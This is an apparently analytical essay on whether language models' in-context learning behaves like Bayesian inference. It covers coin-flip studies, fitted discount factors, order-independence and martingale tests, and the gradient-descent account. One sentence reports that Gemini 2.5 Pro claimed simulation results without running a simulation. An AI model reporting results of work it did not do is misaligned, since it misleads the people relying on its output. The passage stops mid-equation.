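Describing a random source in the prompt can have little effect on a model's predictions. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Gupta, Corona and colleagues told language models how often a coin lands heads, then measured the probability the models gave to heads on the next flip. Models without instruction tuning (extra training in following requests) mostly answered between 60% and 80%, whatever frequency they were told. Showing the models a series of flips worked much better, but they appeared to give older flips less weight than recent ones.

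### The experiment

Gupta and colleagues used small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from each model's output, rescaled them to add up to 1, and averaged over 50 wordings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". With no flips in the prompt, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails.

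Error here is total variation distance, which for two outcomes is the difference between the model's probability of heads and the correct one. A model that answers 0.7 for a coin with a bias of 0.2 has an error of 0.5. Three flips in the prompt reduced the error considerably and more flips reduced it further, but some error remained after 100. Larger models did not do better, and in a family ranging from 70 million to 12 billion weights, the largest usually had a greater error than the smaller ones.

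To track how the models updated after each flip, Gupta and colleagues generated sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads was 0.75 for the first 50 and 0.25 for the rest. A Bayesian who assumes the coin's bias is fixed adapts slowly to the change. If the flips match their expected frequencies, this Bayesian predicts heads with probability 0.74 just before the change, 0.66 ten flips after it, and 0.50 at the end. The models moved towards the new bias faster than this Bayesian would.

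A small change to the Bayesian formula fits this behaviour. Before adding each new flip, the modified version multiplies both counts, a for heads and b for tails, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

a ← γa + 1 and b ← γb after heads

a ← γa and b ← γb + 1 after tails

The predicted probability of heads is still a/(a + b). Suppose a and b both start at 1 and γ is 0.8. Four heads bring a to 3.36 and reduce b to 0.41. Four tails then reduce a to 1.38 and bring b to 3.12, so the prediction is 1.38/4.50, or 0.31. Four tails followed by four heads give 0.69. With no discounting (γ = 1), both orders give 0.50.

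Gupta and colleagues found the γ that best matched each model. In a long sequence, the weights on past flips add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough measure of how many recent flips the model uses.

| Model | Fitted γ | Effective memory in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
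| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |

The paper suggests that the time horizon is specific to the architecture. But the two Llama models have the same architecture and very different discount factors, so training must affect it too. The instruction-tuned model discounted older evidence more heavily than the base model in the Llama and Gemma pairs, but less heavily in the Mistral pair.

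Some discounting is correct here because the coin changed. By a rough calculation, the constant γ that minimizes expected squared error on this sequence is about 0.9, and Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct all have values close to that. This standard relies on hindsight, since nobody could know in advance that the coin would change exactly once. A predictor with a discount factor near 0.3 reacts so strongly to each flip that it would do worse on this sequence than one that never discounted.

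### A wrong prior or a wrong update

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come mainly from poor priors rather than faulty updating. The two faults produce different patterns of error. Suppose a model starts with prior counts of 7 heads and 3 tails, which give heads a probability of 0.70, and then updates correctly. It predicts heads with probability 0.61 after four heads and four tails, and 0.52 after 50 of each. The error from a wrong prior shrinks as flips accumulate and doesn't depend on their order.

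The error from discounting depends on the order of the flips and persists however long the sequence is. For a fair coin, the prediction keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.13 when γ is 0.88 and 0.30 when γ is 0.47. Without discounting, the standard deviation would be about 0.05 after 100 flips and would keep falling.

The conclusion about priors is therefore plausible for the first few predictions but not for later ones. The fitted rule discounts the prior along with the flips, and with a discount factor of 0.88, less than 1% of the prior is left after 40 flips. A poor prior can't explain an error that remains after 100 flips. Discounting could explain it, and so could a constant preference for the word "heads" that acts on the output regardless of the evidence. If the coin's bias doesn't change, discounting older flips is a faulty way to update, so Gupta and colleagues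 can call the updating sound only if the standard they judge it by includes the discount.

### Three mechanisms with nearly the same curve

At least three mechanisms would produce this discounting. One is a leaky counter, which applies the rule above literally. Another is a Bayesian who expects the coin to change. Suppose that before each flip there is a one-in-five chance that someone replaces the coin with a new one, whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The Bayesian considers every possible time of the last replacement, weights each by how well it explains the flips, and averages the predictions.

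The third mechanism is attention that fades with distance. If an attention head's score falls by 0.22 for every step back in the sequence, each flip gets 0.8 times the weight of the one after it, because attention converts scores to weights exponentially. A head that averages the flips with these weights also discounts older flips. The table gives the probability of heads on the next flip under each mechanism.

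| Mechanism | After HHHHTTTT | After TTTTHHHH | After HHHH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, fixed coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Leaky counter, γ = 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Bayesian, one-in-five chance of a new coin | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Fading attention, no prior | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The order effect rules out the fixed-coin Bayesian with any prior, but it barely distinguishes the other three models. A run of heads distinguishes them better. After one, the leaky counter is more confident than the fixed-coin Bayesian, because it has discounted some of its prior, while the Bayesian who expects change is less confident. This test isn't decisive, because small changes to a model change its predictions. For example, a counter that discounts the flips but keeps its prior intact would predict another head with probability 0.80 after four heads.

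The three mechanisms can also occur together. Expecting change is a reason to discount older evidence, a leaky counter is an algorithm for doing so, and fading attention could implement that algorithm. A network trained on text whose subject keeps changing might learn fading attention because it approximates the Bayesian answer.

Unlike the leaky counter, the Bayesian discounts older flips by an amount that depends on the later ones. After four heads followed by four tails, the Bayesian in the table is 85% sure that the coin has changed since the last head. A long mixed run would have given much less reason to think so. The leaky counter multiplies the weight of a flip by 0.8 at every step, whatever the later flips are.

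### The same problem in people

Psychologists met this difficulty earlier. When people press one of two buttons in response to a random series of stimuli, they are faster if the latest stimulus continues a recent run of repetitions or alternations, even though the run doesn't predict what comes next. In *Sequential effects*, Yu and Cohen (2009) compared two Bayesian explanations. In the first, people believe that the probability of a repetition is unknown but fixed. In the second, they believe that this probability stays the same from one trial to the next with probability s and is otherwise drawn again at random.

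On the fixed account, the effect should weaken as evidence accumulates. It was equally strong in both halves of an experiment with over 1,500 trials, which favours the belief in change. But Yu and Cohen also showed that the changing-world calculation is close to a much simpler one. If P is the current probability of a repetition, and x is 1 for a repetition and 0 for an alternation, then

next P ≈ (1 − s)/2 + s(x/3 + 2P/3)

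The second bracket moves the prediction a third of the way towards the latest outcome, and the possibility of a change then pulls it back towards one half. The weight of old evidence is multiplied by about 2s/3 on each trial, as in a leaky counter. The approximation gets worse when changes are rare, so it wouldn't suit the models with discount factors near 0.9.

Yu and Cohen estimated a discount factor of 0.57 for people. The exact Bayesian calculation that best matches this factor has s = 0.77, as though people expected a change about every four trials. The simple filter fitted the reaction times at least as well as the exact calculation, so the data supported discounting but didn't show whether people were reasoning about change.

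Older evidence might also be discounted because precise beliefs take more of the brain's resources to hold, as Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*. They asked people which of two rods lightning would strike, with a fixed probability in each block of trials. Even after watching 200 strikes, people leaned towards whatever had just happened. Limited precision produces exponential forgetting even if people don't believe the probability is changing. A rival account assumes instead that unpredictable environments take more resources to represent. People's predictions were biased *away* from some more distant outcomes, and only the precision account reproduced that. A limit on precision might apply to networks too, although the coin experiments don't test for it.

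Other evidence from human behaviour favours flexible discounting. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which surprising observations signalled a lasting change in some blocks and a one-off outlier in others. People adjusted more after a surprise in the blocks with lasting changes than in those with outliers, whereas a counter with a fixed discount would respond the same way in both.

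### Dice, Gaussian means and attention

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extended the coin experiment to a die and a normal distribution. The die's most likely face changed after 50 of 100 rolls, and the normal distribution's mean changed from 2 to −2 at the same point. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. The best-fitting discount factor was below 1 for every model on both tasks.

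Their γ is defined differently from Gupta's, so the same value produces somewhat different forgetting. They raise the whole posterior distribution to the power γ before each update, which for a coin with a uniform prior discounts the flips but leaves the prior intact. With γ = 0.8, four heads then four tails give a probability of heads of 0.36, compared with 0.31 under Gupta's definition.

Zhang and colleagues also divide the error into two parts: the divergence between the language model and the best-fitting discounted filter, and the divergence between that filter and the true probabilities. The first part was typically less than 13% of the total, so they call the models proficient discounted updaters. We can fairly conclude that the discounted filter describes the models well. But they count discounting as misspecification, not as an error in updating, so the division can't show that the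 updating is sound. The second part would also be above zero for an ideal reasoner, who needs some evidence before noticing that the die has changed.

Zhang and colleagues contradict themselves about attention. In the introduction, they write that the quality of inference is "decoupled" from the size of attention scores. But in the results, they report a correlation of −0.85 between the attention that Llama-3.1-8B's final layer gave to past rolls and the model's divergence from the discounted filter, meaning that more attention was associated with a closer fit. They then call attention a primary modulator of the model's accuracy.

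Gupta and colleagues had found essentially no relation. In sequences where the middle flips came from one coin and the outer flips from another, the correlations between attention to each group and the quality of the estimate were 0.02 and −0.03. The two results don't directly conflict, because Gupta and colleagues measured quality against the undiscounted posterior, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the discounted one. The −0.85 also comes from one model on one task, and its data points are successive steps of a growing sequence, so attention to past rolls and closeness of fit might both increase just because the sequence gets longer.

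Neither study altered the attention to see whether the predictions changed. A head's attention pattern also doesn't directly show how much weight a network gives to each piece of evidence. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) prove in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* that a transformer can approximate a Bayesian who averages over possible change points. In their construction, a head attends equally to all earlier examples, and the network uses the result to compute running totals. Later layers subtract the total at each possible change point from the latest total, which leaves only the evidence since then. A network built this way would discount old evidence even though the attention of the head that collects it doesn't fade with distance.

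### Separating the explanations

The clearest evidence on why networks discount older evidence comes from small ones trained from scratch, because researchers can control how often the source changes. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers only on sources that never change, then replaced the source's transition probabilities after 256 tokens. The networks behaved like a Bayesian who still assumes the source hasn't changed. When both of the source's independent parts had changed, the networks' loss 768 tokens later was still about 0.35 bits per token higher than on an unchanged source. A causal transformer therefore doesn't have to discount older evidence.

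Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, instead trained networks on binary sequences with unannounced changes. Transformers and recurrent networks came close to the optimal Bayesian predictor for the pattern of changes they were trained on. When the changes came at regular intervals, the networks learned the timing and did as well as a predictor given the times to reset its counts, which a predictor that discounts older evidence at a constant rate could not do.

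Dudley and colleagues trained transformers on regression sequences in which the hidden weights changed once, between the 10th and 20th of 30 examples. The networks closely matched the Bayesian average over possible change points. In a variant where the new weights were roughly the negative of the old ones, a network given the change point in advance used the old examples to predict the new ones, so it had learned when old evidence was still useful instead of simply discounting it.

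These results make a fixed architectural cause unlikely, but they don't show what the pretrained language models are doing. The best available test of such a model is in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), where Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-1B with 1,000 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 300 and standard deviation 100, then changed the mean to 700. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value, while their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to its earlier level.

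A leaky counter would produce a similar pattern, even though the pattern looks like a reasoner becoming uncertain and then settling. When 5% of the counter's weight is still on the old numbers, its mean is 680, which is nearly right, but its standard deviation is 133, a third too high. How long the wider spread lasts is more informative. With the discount factor of 0.88 that Gupta and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1-8B, the old numbers would have less than 1% of the weight after 37 new ones, but the wider spread lasted for at least 150 numbers, even if half the tokens were commas. The comparison is loose because the two Llama models differ in size and version, but it suggests that the discount depends on the task.

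Sarfati and colleagues also report that, over several changes in one sequence, the model showed signs of learning how to adapt. This favours a mechanism that estimates the rate of change. A more direct test would be to give one pretrained model sequences with different rates of change, including zero, and fit a separate discount to each. On a long stationary sequence, a Bayesian who learns the rate would discount older evidence less and less, whereas a leaky counter's discount would stay the same. Gupta and colleagues showed their models stationary sequences, but the discount factors they report come from the sequence with a change in the middle.

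Testing whether fading attention causes the discount requires an intervention. Researchers could equalise the attention that each head gives to the flips, without changing its total, and fit the discount again. If the discount disappeared, fading attention would be a cause. If it survived, it would have to come from another part of the network, such as later layers that compare running totals as in Dudley's construction.

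## Tests of order-independence and the Bayesian account

Order effects rule out Bayesian inference that assumes the coin's bias is fixed. The same argument applies beyond coin flips, because one influential theory holds that in-context learning in general is Bayesian inference.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, started from the fact that documents hang together. A short biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts text well has to work out which hidden pattern, or *concept*, a document follows. Given a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German, Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, and then Marie Curie, the same inference would identify the concept behind the examples and lead to "Polish". In symbols:

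p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is the posterior predictive, with the concept in place of the coin's bias.

A prompt like this is improbable as ordinary text, since biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues modelled documents using hidden Markov models, in which a chain of unseen states produces the words and the concept sets the probabilities of moving between states. They proved that the most probable answer still converges to the right one if each example provides more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural transitions between examples can provide against it. With a net gain of 1 nat per example, five examples favour the right concept by a factor of about 148.

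Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on 1,000 synthetic documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and in-context learning failed when all the training documents shared one concept. These results support the idea that hidden concepts matter, but they don't show that the networks computed a posterior. When the same four examples were put in all 24 possible orders, the accuracy of a four-layer transformer differed by 10% to 40% between orders.

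### From exchangeability to a test

Suppose someone believes that observations are independent once a hidden quantity θ is known, and has a prior π over θ. The probability of a sequence is then

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) × … × p(xₙ | θ) × π(θ) dθ

Reordering the observations only reorders the product, so these beliefs are exchangeable. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved the converse: under mild conditions, anyone whose probabilities are exchangeable for sequences of every length has probabilities of this form, for some θ and some prior. On data of this kind, making exchangeable predictions is therefore equivalent to predicting like a Bayesian. But the theorem is only about the probabilities, so a network that counted heads and tails and applied the Beta formula would make exchangeable predictions without representing a prior anywhere.

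Nobody can test every order. Even 25 heads and 25 tails have about 126 trillion arrangements. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability instead. If order doesn't matter, the next observation can swap places with the one k steps ahead, so the two must have the same distribution given the data so far:

P(Xₙ₊₁ = x | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(Xₙ₊ₖ = x | x₁, …, xₙ)

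Given n observations, a language model reaches step n+k by generating the ones in between. These contain no new information about the source, so adding them to the prompt shouldn't change the model's prediction on average, which is called the *martingale property*.

The Beta formula passes. After four heads and one tail, starting from a = b = 1, the probability of heads is 5/7. If the model generates a head, the probability rises to 6/8, and if it generates a tail, it falls to 5/8. The average is

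(5/7 × 6/8) + (2/7 × 5/8) = 40/56 = 5/7

Exchangeability implies the martingale property, but the reverse doesn't hold. The table shows the check applied to three of the procedures that might explain the coin-flip results.

| Procedure | P(heads) after HHHH | Average after one more self-generated flip | Affected by order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, fixed coin | 0.83 | 0.83 | No |
| Leaky counter, γ = 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Yes |
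| Bayesian, one-in-five chance of a new coin | 0.74 | 0.69 | Yes |

The leaky counter passes the check exactly, despite its order effect. The Bayesian who expects change fails, because the coin may have been replaced by the time of the later flip. Passing is therefore neither sufficient for being Bayesian in the relevant sense nor necessary for being coherent. But the check does separate these two mechanisms, whose order effects were almost identical.

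### What Falck and colleagues found

They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in fewer conditions, GPT-4. These models date from 2020 to 2023, and the results describe that generation. There were three experiments, and in each the prompt stated that the observations were independent draws from one distribution:

- binary sequences in which 1 had a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
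- numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1, 0 or 1 and variance 1
- short text records of patients, half of whom had a symptom, where the probability of a disease was 0.7 with the symptom and 0.3 without it

Falck and colleagues showed a model up to 100 observations and had it continue the sequence, usually 200 separate times. They then calculated two statistics. The first is the average of the first half of each continuation minus the average of the second half. If 1s made up 30% of the first half and 36% of the second, it would be −0.06. The second is the difference between how often a 1 comes immediately after a 1 and how often it comes k places after a 1. Both should be close to zero. To allow for chance, they ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian model and checked whether the language model's statistics fell inside the resulting 95% intervals.

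With 50 binary observations and continuations of 25, most models were inside the intervals, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Models fell outside the intervals more often with continuations of 100. On the normal distribution with mean −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on continuations half as long as the data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient records.

Falck and colleagues recognised that failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than failures on short ones. If a model has a 1% chance of slipping out of the task at each step, it has a 22% chance of slipping at least once over 25 steps and a 63% chance over 100. They therefore removed outlying continuations and gave most weight to the short ones. They also suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the binary task than the largest GPT-3.

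A third statistic, the spread in the fraction of 1s across continuations, measures how unsure the model is about the coin. For a Bayesian, four times as much data should halve the spread. Falck and colleagues measured this for a fair coin with short continuations, where all the models roughly satisfied the martingale property. The spread shrank at close to the Bayesian rate for Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3, and more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips.

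Underweighting all the evidence equally can't explain the slow shrinkage, because a reasoner who does this has a wider spread than a Bayesian, but one that shrinks at the same rate. Discounting older flips could explain it. A leaky counter, which discounts older flips, passes the other two checks but fails this one, because flips beyond the length of its memory don't narrow its spread any further.

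### Averaging over orders

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025, revised 2026), Chlon, Khamis and colleagues accept that transformers are not exact Bayesians on exchangeable data, but argue that order-independence is the wrong standard. A transformer has to read unordered examples in some order, and its positional encoding gives it information about that order. They propose measuring how much worse the model predicts than a Bayesian, and how much of that loss comes from having to use one arbitrary order.

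They measure both in log loss. For a given set of examples, take the model's prediction under each order, and also the average of those predictions. Then

average excess loss of a single order = excess loss of the averaged prediction + J

J is never negative, and it is zero if order has no effect. A model could be sensitive to order and still perform only slightly worse because of it.

On binary sequences of 256 observations, the excess loss of a single order was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B, after Chlon and colleagues mixed in a 1% uniform distribution to prevent extreme predictions. These losses are small, but after 256 observations almost any sensible way of counting gives nearly the same answer, so shorter sequences are a better test. With four possible symbols and one example, the 7B model's averaged prediction was closer to the Bayesian one than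 to the raw frequencies by 3.3 bits. Raw frequencies are a weak comparison, though, because they give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. The comparison with a rule that adds one to every count, which is itself Bayesian with a uniform prior, showed no consistent difference.

Predictions that are Bayesian on average over orders are weak evidence of a Bayesian mechanism, because averaging can remove the errors that would identify a different one. The leaky counter, for example, discounts old evidence. After six heads and two tails, it predicts heads with probability 0.56 if the tails come last and 0.86 if they come first. Averaged over all 28 orders, its prediction is 0.73, close to the exact Bayesian prediction of 0.70, and the excess loss is under 0.004 bits.

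The averaged standard still excludes a constant preference for "heads" and a failure to use the counts at all, because both would survive the averaging. It is also sensible for anyone who mainly wants good predictions, and averaging over several orders is a practical way to get them. But meeting it is much weaker evidence about the algorithm than passing the original test.

Averaging over prompt orders also doesn't remove the martingale failures that Falck and colleagues found. They shuffled the observed data afresh for each continuation, so their results were already averaged over those orders.

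An earlier version of the reply reported a gap for gpt-4o-mini, on sequences with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, that fell from 0.74 after 10 flips to 0.26 after 50. Some of this gap may not be a violation, because an exact Bayesian's prediction also changes with every flip. Starting from Beta(1,1), after five heads and five tails, the probability of heads becomes 7/13 if the next flip is a head and 6/13 if it is a tail, a difference of 0.077. After 25 of each, the difference is 1/53, or 0.019. The average remains 1/2, as the martingale property requires. Even an exact Bayesian would therefore show a gap that shrinks with more data, but subtracting that gap would leave most of the reported one unexplained at both lengths.

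### Is positional encoding the cause?

Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on coin flips and varied only the positional encoding. Without a positional encoding, the variance of the predictions across orderings of the flips was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero apart from rounding error. With any of four common encodings, it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. They conclude that order effects come from the encoding and not from the architecture.

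The design of these networks guaranteed the first figure, because without a positional encoding they pooled information across positions in a way that ignores order. An ordinary language model, by contrast, predicts from its last position and has a causal mask, so it treats early and late tokens differently even without a positional encoding.

The sizes of the order effects are also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. A variance of 10⁻⁶ means predictions typically differ by about 0.001 between orders. For the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, the typical difference was 0.07. Its variance was 5.1 × 10⁻³, at least 5,000 times that of the small networks, which also had positional encodings. Positional encodings make order effects possible, but something else must make them so large in Qwen, and the obvious candidate is training on text in which order matters.

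An intervention on Qwen2.5-7B gives better evidence that the effect of order comes from position information. Chlon and colleagues kept the weights and the text fixed and renumbered the positions so that every example started at the same number. This reduced the variance across orders by a factor of 21, whereas giving the examples random positions did not reduce it. In a control task where the first example was more relevant, the renumbering raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats, so position information had been helping the model there.

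In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that position does not explain every departure from Bayesian inference. They trained transformers on bandit problems, such as the slot-machine game that GPT-3 played. In theory, with unlimited data and capacity, such a network should learn Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that draws one hypothesis from the posterior and takes the best action under it. The trained networks often chose almost as Thompson sampling would, but they consistently failed both the martingale test and a test of whether their choices depended only on the relevant summary of past payouts. Forcing the networks to ignore order did not remove the failures.

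Order-independence is only part of what Bayesian inference requires. If payouts are normally distributed with a known spread, payouts of 1 and 3 carry the same information about an option's mean as two payouts of 2. A network can treat 1, 3 and 3, 1 identically and still respond differently to 2, 2. Positional encoding can't explain that error. However, Chen and colleagues test whether the average difference is exactly zero, so a network could fail their tests by an amount too small to matter in practice.

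### What a failed test leaves standing

A clear failure of order-independence rules out exact Bayesian inference with independent observations for the models and prompts tested, but it is consistent with at least two other Bayesian accounts.

One explanation is a Bayesian core with positional disturbance, in which the network computes roughly the right posterior and positional information then distorts the result. Chlon and colleagues found some evidence for the core inside Qwen2.5-7B. They could read the number of 1s so far and the length of the sequence almost perfectly from the model's activations. They then copied a small part of the activations from one prompt into another with different counts, which restored 88% of the difference between the two predictions at one layer. Copying a random part of the same size restored none. This suggests the model uses something like a count, but the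 experiment doesn't show which kind, because prompts with different total counts usually have different *discounted* counts too.

When Chlon and colleagues renumbered the positions in the coin task, the loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. If the order effect were only a disturbance, removing it should have lowered the loss. The rise might therefore be evidence that the effect is more than a disturbance, or the model might predict less accurately with position numbers that were not in its training data.

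In the other surviving account, the predictor is a Bayesian who thinks order matters. Aswadi and colleagues describe a counterpart to de Finetti's theorem, due to Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, for beliefs that depend only on the first symbol and on how often each pair of consecutive symbols occurs. Someone with such beliefs treats the flips as a Markov chain. With uniform priors, this person gives heads a probability of 3/4 after HTHTHT, because both earlier tails were followed by heads, and 1/4 after HHHTTT. The fixed-coin Bayesian gives heads 1/2 in both cases.

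In Xie and colleagues' theory, which uses hidden Markov models, the examples in a prompt are not independent, so the ideal predictor may depend somewhat on their order. The failures that Falck and colleagues found therefore refute a simpler version of the theory, in which a language model treats a list of examples as independent draws, but do not directly refute Xie and colleagues' version. Falck and colleagues told the models that the draws were independent, so a Bayesian who understood and believed the prompt would have ignored order. But the coin experiments had already shown that language models often make little use of a description of the source.

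This account, like any Bayesian account, is testable only if researchers state the prior in advance. Xie and colleagues generated their own training data, so they could in principle compute the exact posterior for each of the 24 orders and see how much of the variation in accuracy it predicts. If accuracy varied far less across orders for the exact predictor than for the transformer, the order effect would need another explanation.

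### Tests on more recent models

Transformers can avoid these failures. Aswadi and colleagues trained one on flips of coins whose biases were drawn from a uniform prior, then showed it 32 flips, of which 5 were 1s. The frequencies of 1s in the sequences it then generated closely followed Beta(6, 28), the exact posterior.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question many times in one sequence, and read the probability of each option directly from the model. In the example they show for Llama, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt mostly removed the drift. Fine-tuning the models to match their own later predictions also reduced it.

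Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it, and that the property doesn't guarantee good probabilities. The stability also has a simpler explanation, because a model that mostly repeats its earlier answers in proportion to their frequency will satisfy the martingale property whatever probabilities it first gave those answers. Without the sampled answers in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on one set of commonsense questions was 50% when it answered repeatedly and 78% when asked directly. Repeated answering can therefore settle on a worse answer than the model gives when asked directly.

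Models that reason before answering may need a different kind of test. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models invented sets of eight protein classes, the prior, and the exact probability of every experimental result, then asked for the posterior. It did not test whether the order of the results affected the answer. Without reasoning, recent open-weight models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 departed substantially from Bayes' rule after only a few experiments. With reasoning, their answers were almost exact when the posterior had a simple formula. When it did not, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but reported results without running one. Once it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

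The remaining errors on the simple problems were arithmetic mistakes in calculations that otherwise applied Bayes' rule correctly. In these cases, a near-perfect posterior reflects a calculation that the model wrote out in its reasoning, so it is not evidence that a single pass through the network does Bayesian inference. The same models' answers without reasoning suggest that it does not.

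## Order sensitivity as evidence against gradient descent

Order effects also help test the main rival to the Bayesian account, the claim that a transformer performs gradient descent as it reads demonstrations. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A language model's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, so on this account it performs these steps in its intermediate calculations.

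### One step inside an attention layer

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues wrote down parameters that make a single linear attention layer perform one step of gradient descent. Linear attention omits the softmax, which converts attention scores into weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the task is to predict y as w × x, and there are two demonstrations, one with x = 1 and y = 2 and the other with x = 2 and y = 3. With N examples and a learning rate of η, one step on the squared error is

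new w = old w + (η/N) × Σ(y − old w × x) × x

If w starts at 0 and η = 0.25, the updated weight is 0.125 × (2 × 1 + 3 × 2) = 1, so the prediction for a new input of 3 is 3.

The attention layer reaches the same prediction without computing w. It scores each demonstration by multiplying the new input by the demonstration's input, which gives 3 and 6. It then multiplies each score by the demonstration's y, adds the results to get 24, and scales the total by 0.125 to get 3. The layer also subtracts its updated prediction for each demonstration from that demonstration's y, leaving errors of 1 and 1, which a second layer can use to take another step. Reordering the demonstrations changes only the order in which the layer adds the results, so the prediction stays the same.

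When von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on regression problems, its predictions almost exactly matched those of one step of gradient descent. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues later proved that the best possible layer of this kind performs one such step, rescaled in different directions. Von Oswald's group expected their result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in full transformers.

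### The claim about real language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the stronger claim that in-context learning in models trained on ordinary text is implicit finetuning (further training) of the transformer itself. They based this on a linear approximation of attention, in which attending to demonstrations has the same effect on a head's output as adding an update to its weights. Von Oswald's construction instead fits a small linear model inside the transformer.

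They tested two GPT models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification tasks. They compared each model's answers with up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt to its answers after finetuning on the same demonstrations. Of the questions that finetuning had corrected, the smaller model also got about 86% right with demonstrations, and the larger model about 89%. High accuracy alone could produce much of this overlap. On one sentiment task, the smaller model got 93% of all questions right with demonstrations, and 92% of those that finetuning had corrected.

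Dai and colleagues also compared how demonstrations and finetuning changed the output of the attention layers. The average similarity between the two changes was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

### The argument from order

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) argues from order sensitivity that in-context learning is not full-batch gradient descent. If two procedures always give the same output, reordering the examples must change both outputs by the same amount. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before each step, so their order has no effect on the result. Order does affect a language model's output, so the model cannot be performing full-batch descent, either on its own weights or on a small model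 inside it.

To measure the difference, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news articles from the AGNews dataset, in ten of the 40,320 possible orders. They calculated how much the probability of each token in the vocabulary varied across the ten orders, and combined the results into one score. They then finetuned the model on the same eight articles. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than finetuning. This remained true when they finetuned with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch, or Adam, which also adapts the step size for each weight. They found the same difference in GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

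They also argued from the weights. In a model of LLaMA's size, von Oswald's construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in certain matrices zero, and LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros. This argument is weaker, because von Oswald's group had pointed out that only the products of these matrices need to match the construction, and much denser matrices can have the same product. Order-independence is a safer test because full-batch gradient descent has this property with any learning rate, number of steps or arrangement of the weights, so a single clear violation excludes every version of it.

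### Descent one example at a time

*Online* gradient descent updates after every example, so it does depend on order. With the two demonstrations above and a learning rate of 0.25, one pass gives w = 1.50 if the example with x = 2 comes last and 1.63 if it comes first.

Dai's finetuning was sequential, with a single pass through the demonstrations in the same order as in the prompt. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) note in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that applying gradient descent sequentially removes the objection based on order sensitivity.

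Shen and colleagues' tests of stochastic gradient descent and Adam are inconclusive because they trained for 200 passes through the eight articles, and the sensitivity to order fell as training continued. After that many passes, a large model can probably fit all eight articles whatever their order. A fairer comparison would use one pass and check the direction of each change. If in-context learning were exactly equivalent to gradient descent, an order that makes "Sports" more likely in context would make it more likely by the same amount after finetuning in that order. Shen and colleagues compared only the overall amount of variation.

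The coin-flip results are compatible with online descent too. Once a leaky counter's total has settled, each flip changes its predicted probability of heads, p, according to

new p = p + (1 − γ) × (x − p)

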